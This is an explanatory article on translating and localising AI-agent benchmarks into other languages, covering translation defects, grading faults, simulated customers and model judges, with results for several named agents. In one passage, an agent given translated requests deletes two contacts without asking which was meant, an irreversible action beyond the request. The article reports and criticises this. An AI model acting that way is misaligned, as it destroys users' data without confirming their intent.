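Most agents would search for *mochila* and tell the customer that the shop doesn't sell it. A better agent might open the order, recognise the *morral* and make the exchange. It could still fail, because the final database has *morral* where the answer key has *mochila*.

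A broken link can also produce a false success. If the shop's policy forbids the exchange, the right outcome is an unchanged order. An agent that never finds the backpack also leaves the order unchanged, so it passes.

Agents sometimes complete a task despite a defect in the translated benchmark. In the machine-translated Japanese test that Yano and colleagues ran, one agent's lookup of a name in katakana failed, so it asked about the spelling, tried "Daiki Johnson" in Latin letters and completed the task. A defect like this doesn't show up in the success rate, so evaluators also need to read some of the successful runs.

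Larger simulated worlds have more details that must still match each other after translation or adaptation. In *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), where the agent works on a simulated phone, a name in the request may also appear in emails, calendar entries and the list of expected actions.

### How BabelFlow keeps the links intact

BabelFlow (September 2026) is the five-step procedure that Kuang and colleagues used to build BabelArena. Language models carry out most of it.

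First, a coding agent (Claude-Opus-4.8) lists the texts used at run time and records which ones have to agree with each other. In the backpack task, it would link the request, the database row, the tool reply and the answer key.

The same agent then sorts the texts into three types:

| Type | What belongs in it | In the backpack task |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Tool and input names, ID numbers, fixed codes, dates, source documents and images | The order number |
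| Translate freely | Instructions, policies, descriptions, scoring rubrics | The returns policy |
| Translate once and reuse | Products, cities, weekdays, display labels, words the grader looks for | "Backpack" |

The agent has to give a reason for any text it leaves untranslated. Either the program needs the exact text, or the text is source material and translating it would change the task. A reviewer can then tell what was left untranslated on purpose from what the translator missed.

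In the third step, a translation model (Qwen-3.7-Plus) receives only the texts that need translating, with placeholders for any codes inside them, so it can't damage the file's structure. Shared names come from a single list, and the software puts each translation where the original text was.

Next, three agents running on different models each compare the translated version with the English one, without seeing the others' reports. They check that the files are complete, that linked texts agree and that the meaning is the same. They also perform the same actions in both versions and compare the tool results, database changes, parser output and grades. In the backpack example, they would discover the break when the English search finds one product and the Spanish search finds none.

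Human reviewers then examine every reported defect, because the checking agents raise false alarms. Real defects go back to the step that caused them. The cycle repeats until the agents and reviewers find no more defects. The reviewers then go through a random sample of tasks from start to end.

### The 40-task trial

Kuang and colleagues tested the procedure by adapting 40 tasks into Chinese, ten from each of their four source benchmarks. They counted tasks with broken references, where names or links don't match, and tasks with behavioural mismatches, where equivalent actions lead to different results or grades.

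| Method | Broken references | Behavioural mismatches | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate each text separately | 8 tasks (20%) | 2 tasks (5%) | 1 |
| Also translate shared names once | 3 tasks (7.5%) | 1 task (2.5%) | 1.78 |
| Full BabelFlow | 1 task (2.5%) | 0 tasks | 3.35 |

The shared list of names accounts for five of the seven tasks whose broken references were fixed but only a third of the extra tokens, so an evaluator with little money should start with that list. The token figures leave out the reviewers' time, which could easily cost more than the tokens.

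The trial covered only 40 tasks, so finding no behavioural mismatches is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Chinese is also a favourable choice, because translation models handle it well and one of the four sources, VitaBench, was originally in Chinese. If the remaining 2.5% rate of broken references held across BabelArena, each language would have about 17 faulty tasks out of 699. The rate could be higher in Khmer or Lao.

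A separate check of translation quality doesn't settle this. On a five-point scale, sampled texts scored 4.28 in high-resource languages, 4.02 in medium-resource ones and 3.91 in low-resource ones. But human experts rated only the high-resource languages. GPT-5.6-Sol rated the rest, and it was also one of the three models that had checked the translations during construction.

One possible defect in BabelArena is the product search in DeepPlanning's shopping tasks, which ranks items by the words they share with the query. Such a defect is harder to spot because every name matches. The agents' searches found nothing 6–17% of the time in English, but 54–69% of the time in low-resource languages. In one Belarusian run, Claude reworded its search many times and found a parka only on its 102nd tool call. In English, it found the parka immediately by searching for "Himalayan".

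Agents caused part of this, for example by searching a Telugu catalogue in English. But simple word matching may also work better for English than for languages whose words change their endings a lot, and a real Belarusian shop might have a better search engine. A side-by-side test that uses the catalogue's exact words would not reveal the problem.

### Checks that need no model

Simple scripts can catch some defects before a paid review. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, had a model translate 50 airline tasks into Chinese, then used a script to check that every ID, date, flight number, airport code and numeral in the English text also appeared in the Chinese. It also flagged any Latin letters that weren't in the English. Such a script finds a missing digit in seconds, but it can't detect that "before Friday" has become "after Friday". To catch errors of that kind,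 Chen relied on a single read-through, with no second translator.

Nguyen and colleagues ran similar checks on 11,416 pairs of texts in SEATauBench and separately compared the names in 14,890 retail order items. The second check would find the two backpacks.

The grader needs a separate check. Chen points out that τ-bench, the customer-service test from which SEATauBench derives, grades agents both by comparing the final database and by searching their replies for required words. The database comparison works in any language if the stored values stay the same, but the word search can fail. If the answer key requires "1200" and an agent writes १२०० in Hindi, a plain text search will mark a correct answer wrong.

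### J-tau moves the customers to Japan

J-tau (Yano and colleagues, October 2026) is a Japanese version of 278 airline, retail and telecom tasks from τ-bench. It also moves the setting from the US to Japan, which SEATauBench's translation process does not do.

They replaced US names, addresses and phone numbers with fictitious Japanese ones, and swapped 20 US airports for Japanese airports, such as New York's JFK for Tokyo's Haneda. They converted prices at 150 yen to the dollar and moved the clock to Japan time. They also changed the database and the values the tools accept, so the cancellation tool now accepts 不要になった, the reason the machine-translated version rejected. Specialists reviewed the translated policies, and those who reviewed the telecom text had worked in customer support.

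These replacements broke some tasks that had worked in English. A simulated customer could no longer work out their own name from their email address, because Latin letters don't show which Japanese characters the name uses. In another task, the passenger lived in Princeton, within easy reach of both the Newark and Philadelphia airports. These had been replaced respectively by Narita, near Tokyo, and Nagasaki, in the far west of Japan, and no town is within easy reach of both. In all, 27 of the 164 airline and retail tasks needed changes because of the move to Japan.

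Yano and colleagues also repaired 18 tasks that were already faulty in English. In some, the customer had several payment cards but no instruction about which to use, so the agent had to guess.

J-tau also corrects the scoring. When an agent returns an empty response or a malformed tool call, τ-bench treats it as a technical fault, retries up to three times, and then leaves the run out of the average. J-tau counts such a run as a failure if the agent caused the error, and discards it only if the simulated customer did. Applying this rule to the English test reduced the telecom score of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, from 98.7% to 52.0%. Scores for the strongest models changed much less.

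The old rule could also hide a language gap, because an agent that makes more malformed calls in Japanese than in English would have more of its Japanese failures left out of the average.

Yano and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the failures in J-tau and in their machine-translated version. In 342 retail runs with the open model GLM-5.2, it attributed 54 failures in the machine-translated version to the test itself, compared with 4 in J-tau. For Qwen3.5-397B, the numbers were 56 and 6. The airline and telecom tasks showed little difference. The main cause of these test-related failures was the same mismatch between Japanese tool descriptions and English-only code that had blocked the cancellation. The comparison is therefore better evidence for keeping tool descriptions and code consistent than for using Japanese names and addresses.

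Even a correct translation can change how a model behaves. The agent's instructions in τ-bench include an unnecessary line about producing output in JSON, a data format for programs. In Japanese, this line led Kimi-K3 to send customers JSON instead of ordinary sentences. It scored 67.0% on telecom tasks in Japanese, compared with 88.9% in English. Removing the line raised the Japanese score to 84.8%, so the line accounted for most of the gap.

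The simulated customer had a similar problem, often ending the conversation too early when its guidelines were in Japanese. When the guidelines were in English and the customer still spoke Japanese, failures attributed to the customer fell from 36 to 12 in GLM-5.2's retail runs. J-tau keeps the Japanese guidelines to stay fully localised, but English guidelines seem better for anyone who mainly wants to measure the agent.

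J-tau has other limits. The search for faulty original tasks used only GLM-5.2 and focused on tasks that the model failed at least twice in three attempts. Some of the generated addresses don't exist. The policies are translations, so the shop still applies the original rules on returns and refunds.

### GAIA-v2-LILT repairs the questions and the answers

GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web searches, files or calculations and have one short correct answer. MAPS includes a machine translation of GAIA. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026) repairs that translation for 165 questions in each of five languages.

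Some translation errors made a correct answer impossible. One question asked for a country's three-letter Olympic code, and the answer was CUB, for Cuba, but the Arabic answer key had the word for a lion cub. The opposite mistake is to leave an answer in English when it should change. A German chess player writes a rook move as Td5, which won't match an answer key that has the English Rd5. In another case, the translator produced Italian instead of German and put the answer in the question.

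Kim and colleagues also changed the content of some questions. They adapted a puzzle about returning bottles on an American road trip to use Korean roads, metric units and a Korean recycling scheme. They adjusted the difficulty as well. One riddle was written backwards in the original, but the translation had put it in normal order, so they reversed the Korean text.

Scripts first checked the translated tasks for text in the wrong language, leaked answers, and missing numbers or links. Language models then answered narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer still fitted the question. A linguist used these results to review every task, and a second linguist and a machine-learning researcher checked the work. They edited between 81% (German) and 100% (Hindi) of the tasks.

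The next table averages the published scores of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which together averaged 73.3% in English.

| Language | Machine translation | After repair | Share of the gap to English closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 32.9% | 49.5% | 41% |
| German | 48.9% | 65.7% | 69% |
| Hindi | 34.2% | 62.0% | 71% |
| Korean | 33.7% | 62.0% | 71% |
| Portuguese | 48.3% | 62.2% | 56% |

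The repairs cut the average gap across all five languages from 33.7 points to 13.0, or by about 61%. They closed 70% of the gap for GPT-5.4 but only 52% for Claude, which had the highest English score.

The 61% may reflect changes in difficulty as well as translation error, because a question about Korean roads could be easier or harder than the American one. Reviewers judged the difficulty by hand, without running an agent. The remaining 13 points don't measure language ability alone, because the attached files stayed in English and an agent may find fewer useful web pages in Arabic.

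Gemini's result changed between the old and new versions in 67.9% of cases where linguists had flagged a mismatch between question and answer, and in 40.6% of cases flagged for unnatural wording, the most common complaint. Many tasks had several problems, and some results would change on any second run, so these figures don't isolate the effect of each repair. They still suggest that a team with a limited budget should check that questions and answers match before fixing unnatural wording.

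### LoWAgent builds the same websites in five languages

*LOWAGENT* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) avoided many translation problems by building the test in all its languages from the start. Its six working websites include a shop, a forum, a railway booking service and a government portal. Each exists in English, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Amharic, with the same code and underlying records. There are 600 tasks in each language, 150 of which involve images, for a total of 3,000 instances.

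A program writes each request by filling a template with names from the website in that language. The request and the page therefore use the same name, which would have prevented the backpack problem. The websites use local scripts, and the Urdu pages run from right to left. Most of the websites show local numerals and currencies, and answers that depend on prices were recalculated to match. The grader treats local and Western numerals as equivalent. Native speakers reviewed the translations, and people carried out every task to confirm that it was possible.

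The scores below are for the 450 text tasks.

| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4% | 84.9% | 82.7% | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6% | 74.7% | 72.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2% | 53.8% | 49.8% | 49.1% | 30.9% |

All the models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so these gaps may be larger than a user would see with normal settings.

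The shop accounts for half of GPT-6 Luna's gap between English and Urdu. The model solved 90.7% of the shop's tasks in English and 44.0% in Urdu, but did equally well in both languages on the forum. GPT-6 Luna's own behaviour is a more likely explanation for the drop than a fault in the Urdu shop. Gemini solved 92.0% of the same Urdu tasks, so nearly all of them must be possible.

However, the localisation is uneven. The airline website keeps US dollars and Western numerals in every language, and all the Amharic websites use Western numerals. The shared records also limit how local a website can be. For example, the railway service covers 22 Indian stations in every version, so Amharic speakers book trains in India.

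### Realism costs comparability

Adapting a test more closely to a country makes it more like the work an agent will do there, but it also adds differences from the English version that have nothing to do with understanding the language. Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues (2026) localised the callers' names, voices and manner of speaking in *τ-Multilingual*, a test of voice agents in six languages. They say their results therefore compare complete localised systems, not the effect of language alone.

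Korean callers in this test give their family name first, as they would in real life. The agents often put the parts of the name into the wrong fields, and their customer lookups succeeded in 26–56% of calls, compared with 81–85% in English. A company with Korean customers needs to know this, but the English version has no equivalent difficulty, and a Korean company might have designed the lookup differently.

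Ray and colleagues also tested the effect of customer names separately on 30 retail tasks. With Mandarin-speaking callers, OpenAI's voice model completed 20.0% of tasks when customers had their original English names, 36.7% when they had Chinese names in Latin letters, and 53.3% when the database stored those names in Chinese characters. In Hindi, switching the database to the local script reduced the same model's score from 63.3% to 36.7%. Google's model was mostly unaffected. With one attempt per task, a 16.7-point difference is only five tasks, so these results are too weak to support a general rule about names. They do show that evaluators can't assume local names will make a test easier or harder.

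The choice depends on what the score is for. To compare languages, an evaluator should change as little as possible beyond the language, as BabelArena does. J-tau's approach is better for predicting how an agent will do in Japan. A team that needs both can run the plain translation and the adapted version with the same agents and report the scores separately. It should also publish a list of the tasks whose content changed, so that others can leave them out when comparing with English.

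### Defects to look for

None of these signs proves that the test is at fault, but each is a good reason to read the runs behind it.

| Defect | How it shows in the results |
|---|---|
| A name differs between the request and the database | Empty lookups, followed by questions about spelling or a claim that the item doesn't exist |
| A tool rejects the translated option in its own description | The agent repeats the same call and gets the same error |
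| The answer key is in the wrong language or format | Several models give the same "wrong" answer |
| The question contains the answer | Agents score higher than in English and make few tool calls |
| The grader or parser expects English labels or numerals | Correct-looking answers fail across a whole type of task |
| New place names break distances or routes | Agents solve the task in English, but none solves the adapted version |
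| Prices changed but the answers did not | Failures cluster in tasks with totals, refunds or price limits |
| The search tool suits only English | Many empty searches and much longer runs, even when the agent succeeds |
| A translated instruction has a side effect | One model's score drops sharply while similar models barely change |
| The simulated customer misreads its guidelines | Conversations end before the agent has finished |
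| The scorer leaves out malformed responses | A weak model scores surprisingly high, and the average covers fewer runs than the evaluator started |

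## Separate the agent's failures from faults in translation and grading

A lower score in another language can have several causes, and only some of them are the agent's fault. *OmnilingualGAIA2*, a benchmark that Meta published in August 2026, includes a task in which the agent has to save 13 apartments, work out their average price and email a broker. Claude Opus 4.7 tried it three times in each language:

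| Language | Successful runs | What went wrong in the others |
|---|---|---|
| English | 3 of 3 | |
| Chinese | 3 of 3 | |
| Indonesian | 2 of 3 | The agent saved one apartment twice. The final list was right, but the grader wanted 13 save actions and counted 14 |
| Japanese | 1 of 3 | The judge rejected the text for leaving out the currency, but accepted the same omission in the third run |
| Spanish | 1 of 3 | The agent skipped the saving step, although it had mentioned the step in its reasoning |

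Spanish and Japanese have the same score, but only the Spanish one is clear evidence of a weaker agent.

A score can rise even when the agent makes more errors. In Yano and colleagues' comparison of their two Japanese versions of τ-bench, GLM-5.2 succeeded in 256 of 342 retail runs in the machine-translated version and 279 in J-tau. But the model used to classify the failures attributed 18 to the agent in the machine-translated version and 23 in J-tau. Excluding failures attributed to the test or the simulated customer, the agent's success rate was 92–93% in both versions.

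### Seven agents in eleven languages

OmnilingualGAIA2 is a translation of GAIA2, an English benchmark set on a simulated phone. It has 160 tasks for each of four abilities: execution (carrying out a series of changes), search (finding and combining information), adaptability (adjusting when something changes during the task) and ambiguity (noticing that a request is unclear or impossible).

Google's open model Gemma 4 translated the tasks into Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian, German, Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, using a shared table of recurring names much like BabelFlow's. Meta's researchers then ran seven agents three times on each task. These are the pass@3 results, averaged over the four abilities:

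| Agent | English | Ten other languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% | 9.9 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 54.2% | 12.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3% | 51.4% | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% | 8.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2% | 50.2% | 12.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 56.6% | 38.2% | 18.4 |

An agent with a small gap between English and the other languages isn't necessarily the best choice. Gemini had the smallest gap, but Claude solved more tasks in the other languages than Gemini did in English.

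Kimi's average lead over Gemini shrank from 4.3 points in English to 0.8 in the other languages, where it fell behind only in adaptability. The researchers write that Kimi fell behind Gemini in those languages, but their averages don't support this. Kimi also ran in different agent software, because it scored near zero in the software the other six used, so small differences between Kimi and Gemini mean little.

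Larger models in the same family didn't close the gap between English and the other languages. Among four Qwen 3.5 models, the pass@1 gap was 8.1 points for the smallest and 12.7 for the largest. The gap grew partly because the largest model scored 31.6% in English and the smallest only 17.8%, which limited how far the smallest model's score could fall. As a share of the English score, performance in the other languages rose slightly, from 55% to 60%. More reasoning didn't remove the gap either. At the highest effort setting tested, Claude's average pass@3 gap in Italian, Japanese and Turkish was 7.8 points, down from 9.2 at the second-highest.

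The choice of translator affected the scores. The researchers had Qwen 3.6 27B, a weaker translator, translate the tasks again, then ran the Gemma and Qwen agents on both translations. With Qwen's translation, pass@1 fell from 31.2% to 27.2% for Gemma and from 32.7% to 28.9% for Qwen. Both scores fell by about 4 points, so neither agent had an advantage on its own family's translation.

### How the researchers divided up the gap

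Meta's researchers had language-model agents review failed runs by Claude Opus 4.7 to find what caused each failure. Each reviewing agent compared a failed run with a successful English run of the same task. It first ruled out crashes, then looked for a translation defect, then a grading fault, and attributed the failure to Claude only if it found neither. If a bad translation had led Claude into a mistake, the reviewing agent attributed the failure to the translation.

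The researchers sampled two groups of tasks that Claude could solve in English. In one group, it never solved the translated version. In the other, it solved the translated version in some runs but not all. The causes were very different:

| Result in the other language | Translation defect | Grading fault | Agent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved | 59% | 8% | 33% |
| Solved in some runs | 12% | 13% | 75% |
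| Both groups, weighted by failed runs | 34.5% | 10.1% | 55.4% |

The pattern makes sense because a wrong word in the answer key makes every attempt fail, while an agent's own mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. An evaluator who looked only at tasks that always fail would blame translation for most of the gap.

For illustration, applying the weighted shares to Claude's 14.0-point pass@1 gap attributes about 7.8 points to agent failures, 4.8 to translation and 1.4 to grading. The agent's 55% share has a 95% interval of 50–61%, but there are stronger reasons than sampling error not to use that figure elsewhere.

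The researchers classified only Claude's failures. All seven agents had the same faulty translations, so an agent that makes more mistakes of its own, such as the smaller Qwen model with its 18.4-point gap, is probably responsible for a larger share of its failures.

The agent's share also varies by language, from 40% in Italian to 77% in Turkish. These are rough estimates, since each is based on only about 15 sampled tasks. The researchers mistakenly write that the share was smallest for Portuguese and Spanish, but their table gives 68% and 63%, both above average.

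Five linguists checked 149 of the labels in seven languages. They could decide 140 cases, and agreed with the automatic label in 128 of them (91%). In Japanese they agreed in only 15 of 22, and attributed several failures to the translation instead of the agent. The linguists saw the automatic label before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree.

The result also depends on which causes the reviewer can choose from. In *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures*, Pahuja, Brokman and colleagues (2026) had a model sort failures on a multilingual version of GAIA by what went wrong in the agent's plan. Plans with the wrong steps or the wrong person, place or thing accounted for a larger share of failures in Kyrgyz, Yoruba and Igbo than in English. Google's translation service had produced the questions in these three languages, but there was no category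 for mistranslated questions. Translation errors may therefore have caused some of the "wrong entity" failures.

Pahuja and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model wrote out the names, dates, sources and steps in a request before planning. This raised Mistral Large 3's accuracy by an average of 5.9 points across seven languages, but by 9.7 points in English. The remedy therefore seems to improve planning in general, and the result gives little support to the idea that the original problem was language.

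### Why translation can be 35% of the gap and 6.4% of the tasks

Meta's researchers also estimate that translation defects affect only 6.4% of the benchmark. This is compatible with the 34.5% above because the two figures have different denominators. The 6.4% is a share of all 6,056 task-language combinations, including the thousands that Claude solved, while the 34.5% is a share of failed runs on tasks that Claude could solve in English.

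The 6.4% comes from the 1,545 combinations in which Claude never solved the translated task:

| Result in English | Never solved in translation | Share due to translation | Number due to translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in every run | 435 | 59% | 257 |
| Solved in some runs | 382 | 16% | 61 |
| Never solved | 728 | 10% | 73 |
| Total | 1,545 | | 391, or 6.4% of 6,056 |

The 6.4% figure covers only tasks that a bad translation made impossible. The researchers treat every task that Claude solved at least once as free of translation defects, yet they blame translation for 12% of the failures on those tasks. The share of tasks with a harmful defect must therefore be higher.

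The same counts show why the 55% figure doesn't fit pass@3. Claude solved 5,008 of the combinations at least once in English and 4,511 in translation, a gap of 8.2 points. This is slightly below the published 9.1 because the count leaves out combinations with too few valid runs. Translation made 318 tasks impossible that Claude could solve in English. If Claude solved all of them at least once after they were repaired, the gap would fall to about 3 points. That is the best case, but it suggests that translation may account for more than half of Claude's pass@3 gap, even though it caused only a third of the failed runs.

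### Two failures that are hard to classify

In one ambiguity task, the user says "Delete my contact from the US", but the phone has two American contacts. In English, the singular "contact" conflicts with there being two matches, and Claude asked which one the user meant in all three runs. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian don't require a plural form, so the translated request could mean one contact or several. Claude deleted both without asking in every run in all three languages.

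The researchers classify this as a translation defect, which is reasonable for a comparison with English because the translated request no longer contains the contradiction the task is meant to test. But a Japanese user could easily say the same sentence and mean one person. Deleting contacts is irreversible, and a careful assistant would check before removing two. For a company that wants to offer the agent in Japan, this is therefore also an agent failure. The company could test whether the missing number explains the difference from English by adding "one" to the Japanese request. If Claude then asked which contact to delete, the explanation would hold, but the company would still have to decide how the agent should handle the vague version.

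The Indonesian run with the duplicate save shows the opposite problem. The user ended up with the right 13 apartments, but the researchers classify the extra save as an agent failure. Claude also failed a run in which it left a guest out of a calendar event and then corrected the mistake. The final event was right, but the correction took extra actions. The researchers concede that such cases are largely measurement faults.

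This matters for the 55% because most of the difference is in the action count. Claude's failure rate was 17.0 points higher outside English. Runs with the wrong number of actions account for 10.6 of these points, and rejected text for 6.2. The researchers don't report how many runs with a wrong count ended in the right state. If many did, 55% is too high. Ignoring the count would also be wrong, because some extra actions do harm, such as deleting a second contact. It would be better to compare the final state and separately list the actions the agent must never take.

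Mixed scripts also make it hard to tell the agent's failures from faults in the test data. In 939 tasks in Chinese, Hindi and Japanese, the researchers found 88 failures related to scripts and blamed 35 of them entirely on Claude. The other 53 involved names that appeared in more than one script in the phone's data. Claude handled these badly, often noticing both forms of a name but searching for only one. Whether the mixed scripts are a defect in the data depends on the purpose of the test. Real address books mix scripts too, so an evaluator who cleans up the data may remove a difficulty that users would face.

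### What the judge's agreement with people shows

Researchers usually test a model judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. The percentage of matching verdicts can be misleading. If 90% of runs fail, a judge that fails everything will agree with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

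A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Meta's researchers had 153 English runs in which the verdict depended on the model judge. The judge and the human graders agreed on 151 of them, or 98.7%. The human graders passed 65.4% of the runs and the judge passed 66.7%, so they would agree by chance on 0.654 × 0.667 + 0.346 × 0.333, or about 55%, of the runs. Kappa is therefore (0.987 − 0.551) / (1 − 0.551), or 0.97.

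The researchers then translated these runs into the ten languages and ran the judge again. Kappa was high, ranging from 0.97 in Chinese to 0.89 in Turkish. The researchers kept the human verdicts from the English runs, assuming that a faithful translation doesn't change whether a run is correct. The test therefore shows that translation rarely changes the judge's verdict, but not how well the judge would assess a message that an agent originally wrote in Turkish, with the mistakes that agents make in Turkish.

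Odd errors can still occur when the average is high. In one Spanish run, the judge rejected a message for misspelling the name "Dupont" as "Dupon", although the agent had spelled it correctly.

The complete grader, which combines the judge with fixed checks such as the action count, agreed with people less often than the judge did. On 414 English runs, it agreed with them 88.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73, and passed about 10 percentage points fewer runs than they did. The judge disagreed with people on only two of its 153 runs, so nearly all the other disagreements must come from the fixed checks. An evaluator who calibrates only the judge would miss them.

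Kappa can mislead when nearly every run has the same result. On the adaptability runs, the automatic grader passed none and human graders passed very few. Agreement was above 87%, but kappa was 0. Reports should therefore give raw agreement and both pass rates alongside kappa.

Results for one judge on one question are weak evidence about other judges or questions. In an experiment in the review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), GPT-4o's agreement with people had a kappa of 0.42 for gender assumptions, 0.14 for gender mistakes and 0.03 for quality. Agreement was weaker still in some low-resource languages.

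Evaluators can also test a judge without human graders. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) damaged copies of good answers, for example by changing numbers or cutting sentences, and asked a judge to choose the better version. The judge saw each pair in both orders and gave the same verdict both times for 63% of pairs in English, 67% in Hindi and 48% in Swahili. These figures are weak evidence about judges in general, because the judge was a small Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and each language had only ten original answers. The method is still useful because an evaluator can damage successful agent runs in the same way, by changing an order number or removing a step, and check whether the judge detects the damage.

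### Simulated customers and real ones

The model that classified failures on J-tau attributed more of GLM-5.2's retail failures to the simulated customer than to the agent. In SEATauBench, the simulated customer made more serious errors in Thai than in English.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated customers with real people, though only in English. They first tested GPT-4o as the agent with different models playing the customer. Its success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That 9-point difference is as large as some of the language gaps in OmnilingualGAIA2.

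They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 for most groups, to do 18 of the tasks with the same agent. The tasks covered six levels of difficulty, based on how often GPT-4o had solved them in five runs with a simulated customer. With American participants, the agent solved 31% of the tasks it had never solved in simulation, but only 39% of those it had solved 60% of the time. Averaged across the six levels, the success rates with simulated and real customers differed by 15.1 percentage points.

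Some of this difference would appear even with a perfect simulation. A task that the agent solves 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the "0%" tasks probably got that score by chance. Rerunning the simulation on the same tasks would show how much of the 15.1 points comes from chance.

Chance in the choice of tasks is less likely to explain the differences between groups, because all the groups drew from the same 18 tasks. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average difference from the simulation was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among participants aged 18 to 34, it was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English and 18.9 for Indian participants. Success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were a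 few points below the rate for young speakers of Standard American English, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones. They blamed the agent for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24% of those with real ones. The real customers more often wrote ambiguously, misunderstood something or followed only part of their instructions. These failures still matter to a company, since its agent will have to serve people who write this way.

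If simulated customers match some English speakers better than others, evaluators have little reason to assume that a simulated Thai customer behaves like a real one. As a first check, they could have a small group of Thai speakers do 20 or 30 of the tasks.

### How to triage a sample of failures

An evaluator can adapt the Meta researchers' method to a smaller test. With fifty failed runs per language, a share near 55% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, which is enough to see whether the agent or the test is the main problem.

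1. **Draw the sample.** Include tasks that the agent solves in English but never in the other language, tasks that it solves only sometimes, and tasks that it fails in both. Weight each group by its number of failed runs. Review some English failures too, because a grading fault that is equally common in English doesn't contribute to the gap.
2. **Set aside runs that didn't finish.** These include crashes and runs that exceeded the model's limit on text length. In OmnilingualGAIA2, up to 44% of an open model's Hindi runs hit this limit, and the researchers had to repeat those that failed because of it.
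3. **Check the translation before looking at the agent's work.** A native speaker reads the request, the relevant data and the answer key, then writes down what a careful assistant should do. If this differs from the correct English outcome, the translation has changed the task.
4. **Check the simulated customer.** The reviewer compares what the customer said with its instructions, and looks for missing facts, invented facts and conversations that ended too early.
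5. **Check the result without looking at the score.** If the final state and the answer are right, the grader is at fault.
6. **Classify the rest as agent failures or unclear.** Some runs have two causes, as with the deleted contacts, and the reviewer should record both.

A second reviewer should label part of the sample without seeing the first reviewer's labels, so that their agreement means something. The evaluator can then test the most common diagnoses by changing one thing at a time:

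| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that supports the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Correct the suspect word, or add the missing detail | Several agents now solve the task |
| Simulated customer | Use another model, or a person | The agent succeeds when the customer gives the right facts |
| Model judge | Submit the same run several times | The verdict changes although the run is the same |
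| Fixed check | Compare only the final state | The run passes, and a person agrees that it should |
| Agent | Keep the test the same and use a stronger agent | The stronger agent succeeds |

Each rerun task needs several attempts before and after the change, because an agent that failed once may succeed the next time even if nothing changed. After repairing the defects, the evaluator should run the whole test again in both languages. Subtracting the estimated share of translation defects from the gap instead would assume that the agent solves every repaired task.

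## Write tasks from a country's own services, websites and habits

A repaired translation can show how well an agent handles another language, but its tasks still come from the original country. For example, an American task might ask the agent to pay last month's electricity bill by card. In Kenya, many households pay in advance through M-Pesa, a mobile-money service, and receive a 20-digit code to type into the meter. A customer may ask for "stima ya 500", meaning 500 shillings' worth of electricity, without giving the company or the meter number. The agent has to find the right meter, pay, and pass on the code, which no translation of the American task would test.

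Websites also differ by country. *LiveAgentBench* (Li, Gu et al., 2026) found that agents sometimes reached the right government website but couldn't find the page with the data. Even school arithmetic can depend on the country. *Jais 3* describes a translated problem about a child who copies out the alphabet several times. The answer key gives 130 letters, which is five times the 26 in the English alphabet. The Arabic alphabet has 28, so an Arabic reader would reasonably answer 140.

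Several benchmarks start from a country's own material instead, but they vary a lot in how much of the task is really local.

### Korean questions that need Korean websites

Korean speakers wrote 300 questions for *K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), with answers on public Korean web pages. One question starts from question 29 of a June 2018 mock university entrance exam. The agent has to identify the poem in that question, find the poet's tenth collection, and give the title of its thirteenth poem. Each question in the set needs at least four steps like these or has at least four conditions that the answer must meet.

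Every agent had one attempt per question and up to ten searches, using Perplexity's search service.

| Model | Developer's country | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | United States | 45.67% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | United States | 30.67% |
| GLM-5.1 | China | 30.67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | China | 30.00% |
| Gemma-4-31B | United States | 23.33% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | China | 12.00% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | United States | 11.33% |
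| K-EXAONE-236B | South Korea | 10.33% |
| A.X-4.0 | South Korea | 5.33% |
| HyperCLOVA X SEED Think 32B | South Korea | 2.33% |

LG's K-EXAONE scored highest among the models released through South Korea's government-funded programme for domestic AI. GPT-5.5 answered more than four times as many questions as K-EXAONE, and the two best Chinese models answered about three times as many.

These low scores are a poor measure of the Korean models' ability in Korean. A.X-4.0 made fewer than two searches per question on average. A fourth Korean model, Kanana-2, has no score because it often wrote tool calls that the test software couldn't read. K-EXAONE tended to find a relevant page and then lose track of the person or thing it was looking for. These are weaknesses in using tools over many steps, and a chatbot could have them and still write excellent Korean.

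The choice of search service also affects scores. On a sample of 100 questions, Gemma scored 29% and K-EXAONE 12% with Perplexity, but 17% and 15% with Exa. Neither service is Korean, and most Koreans would probably try Naver, the largest domestic search engine.

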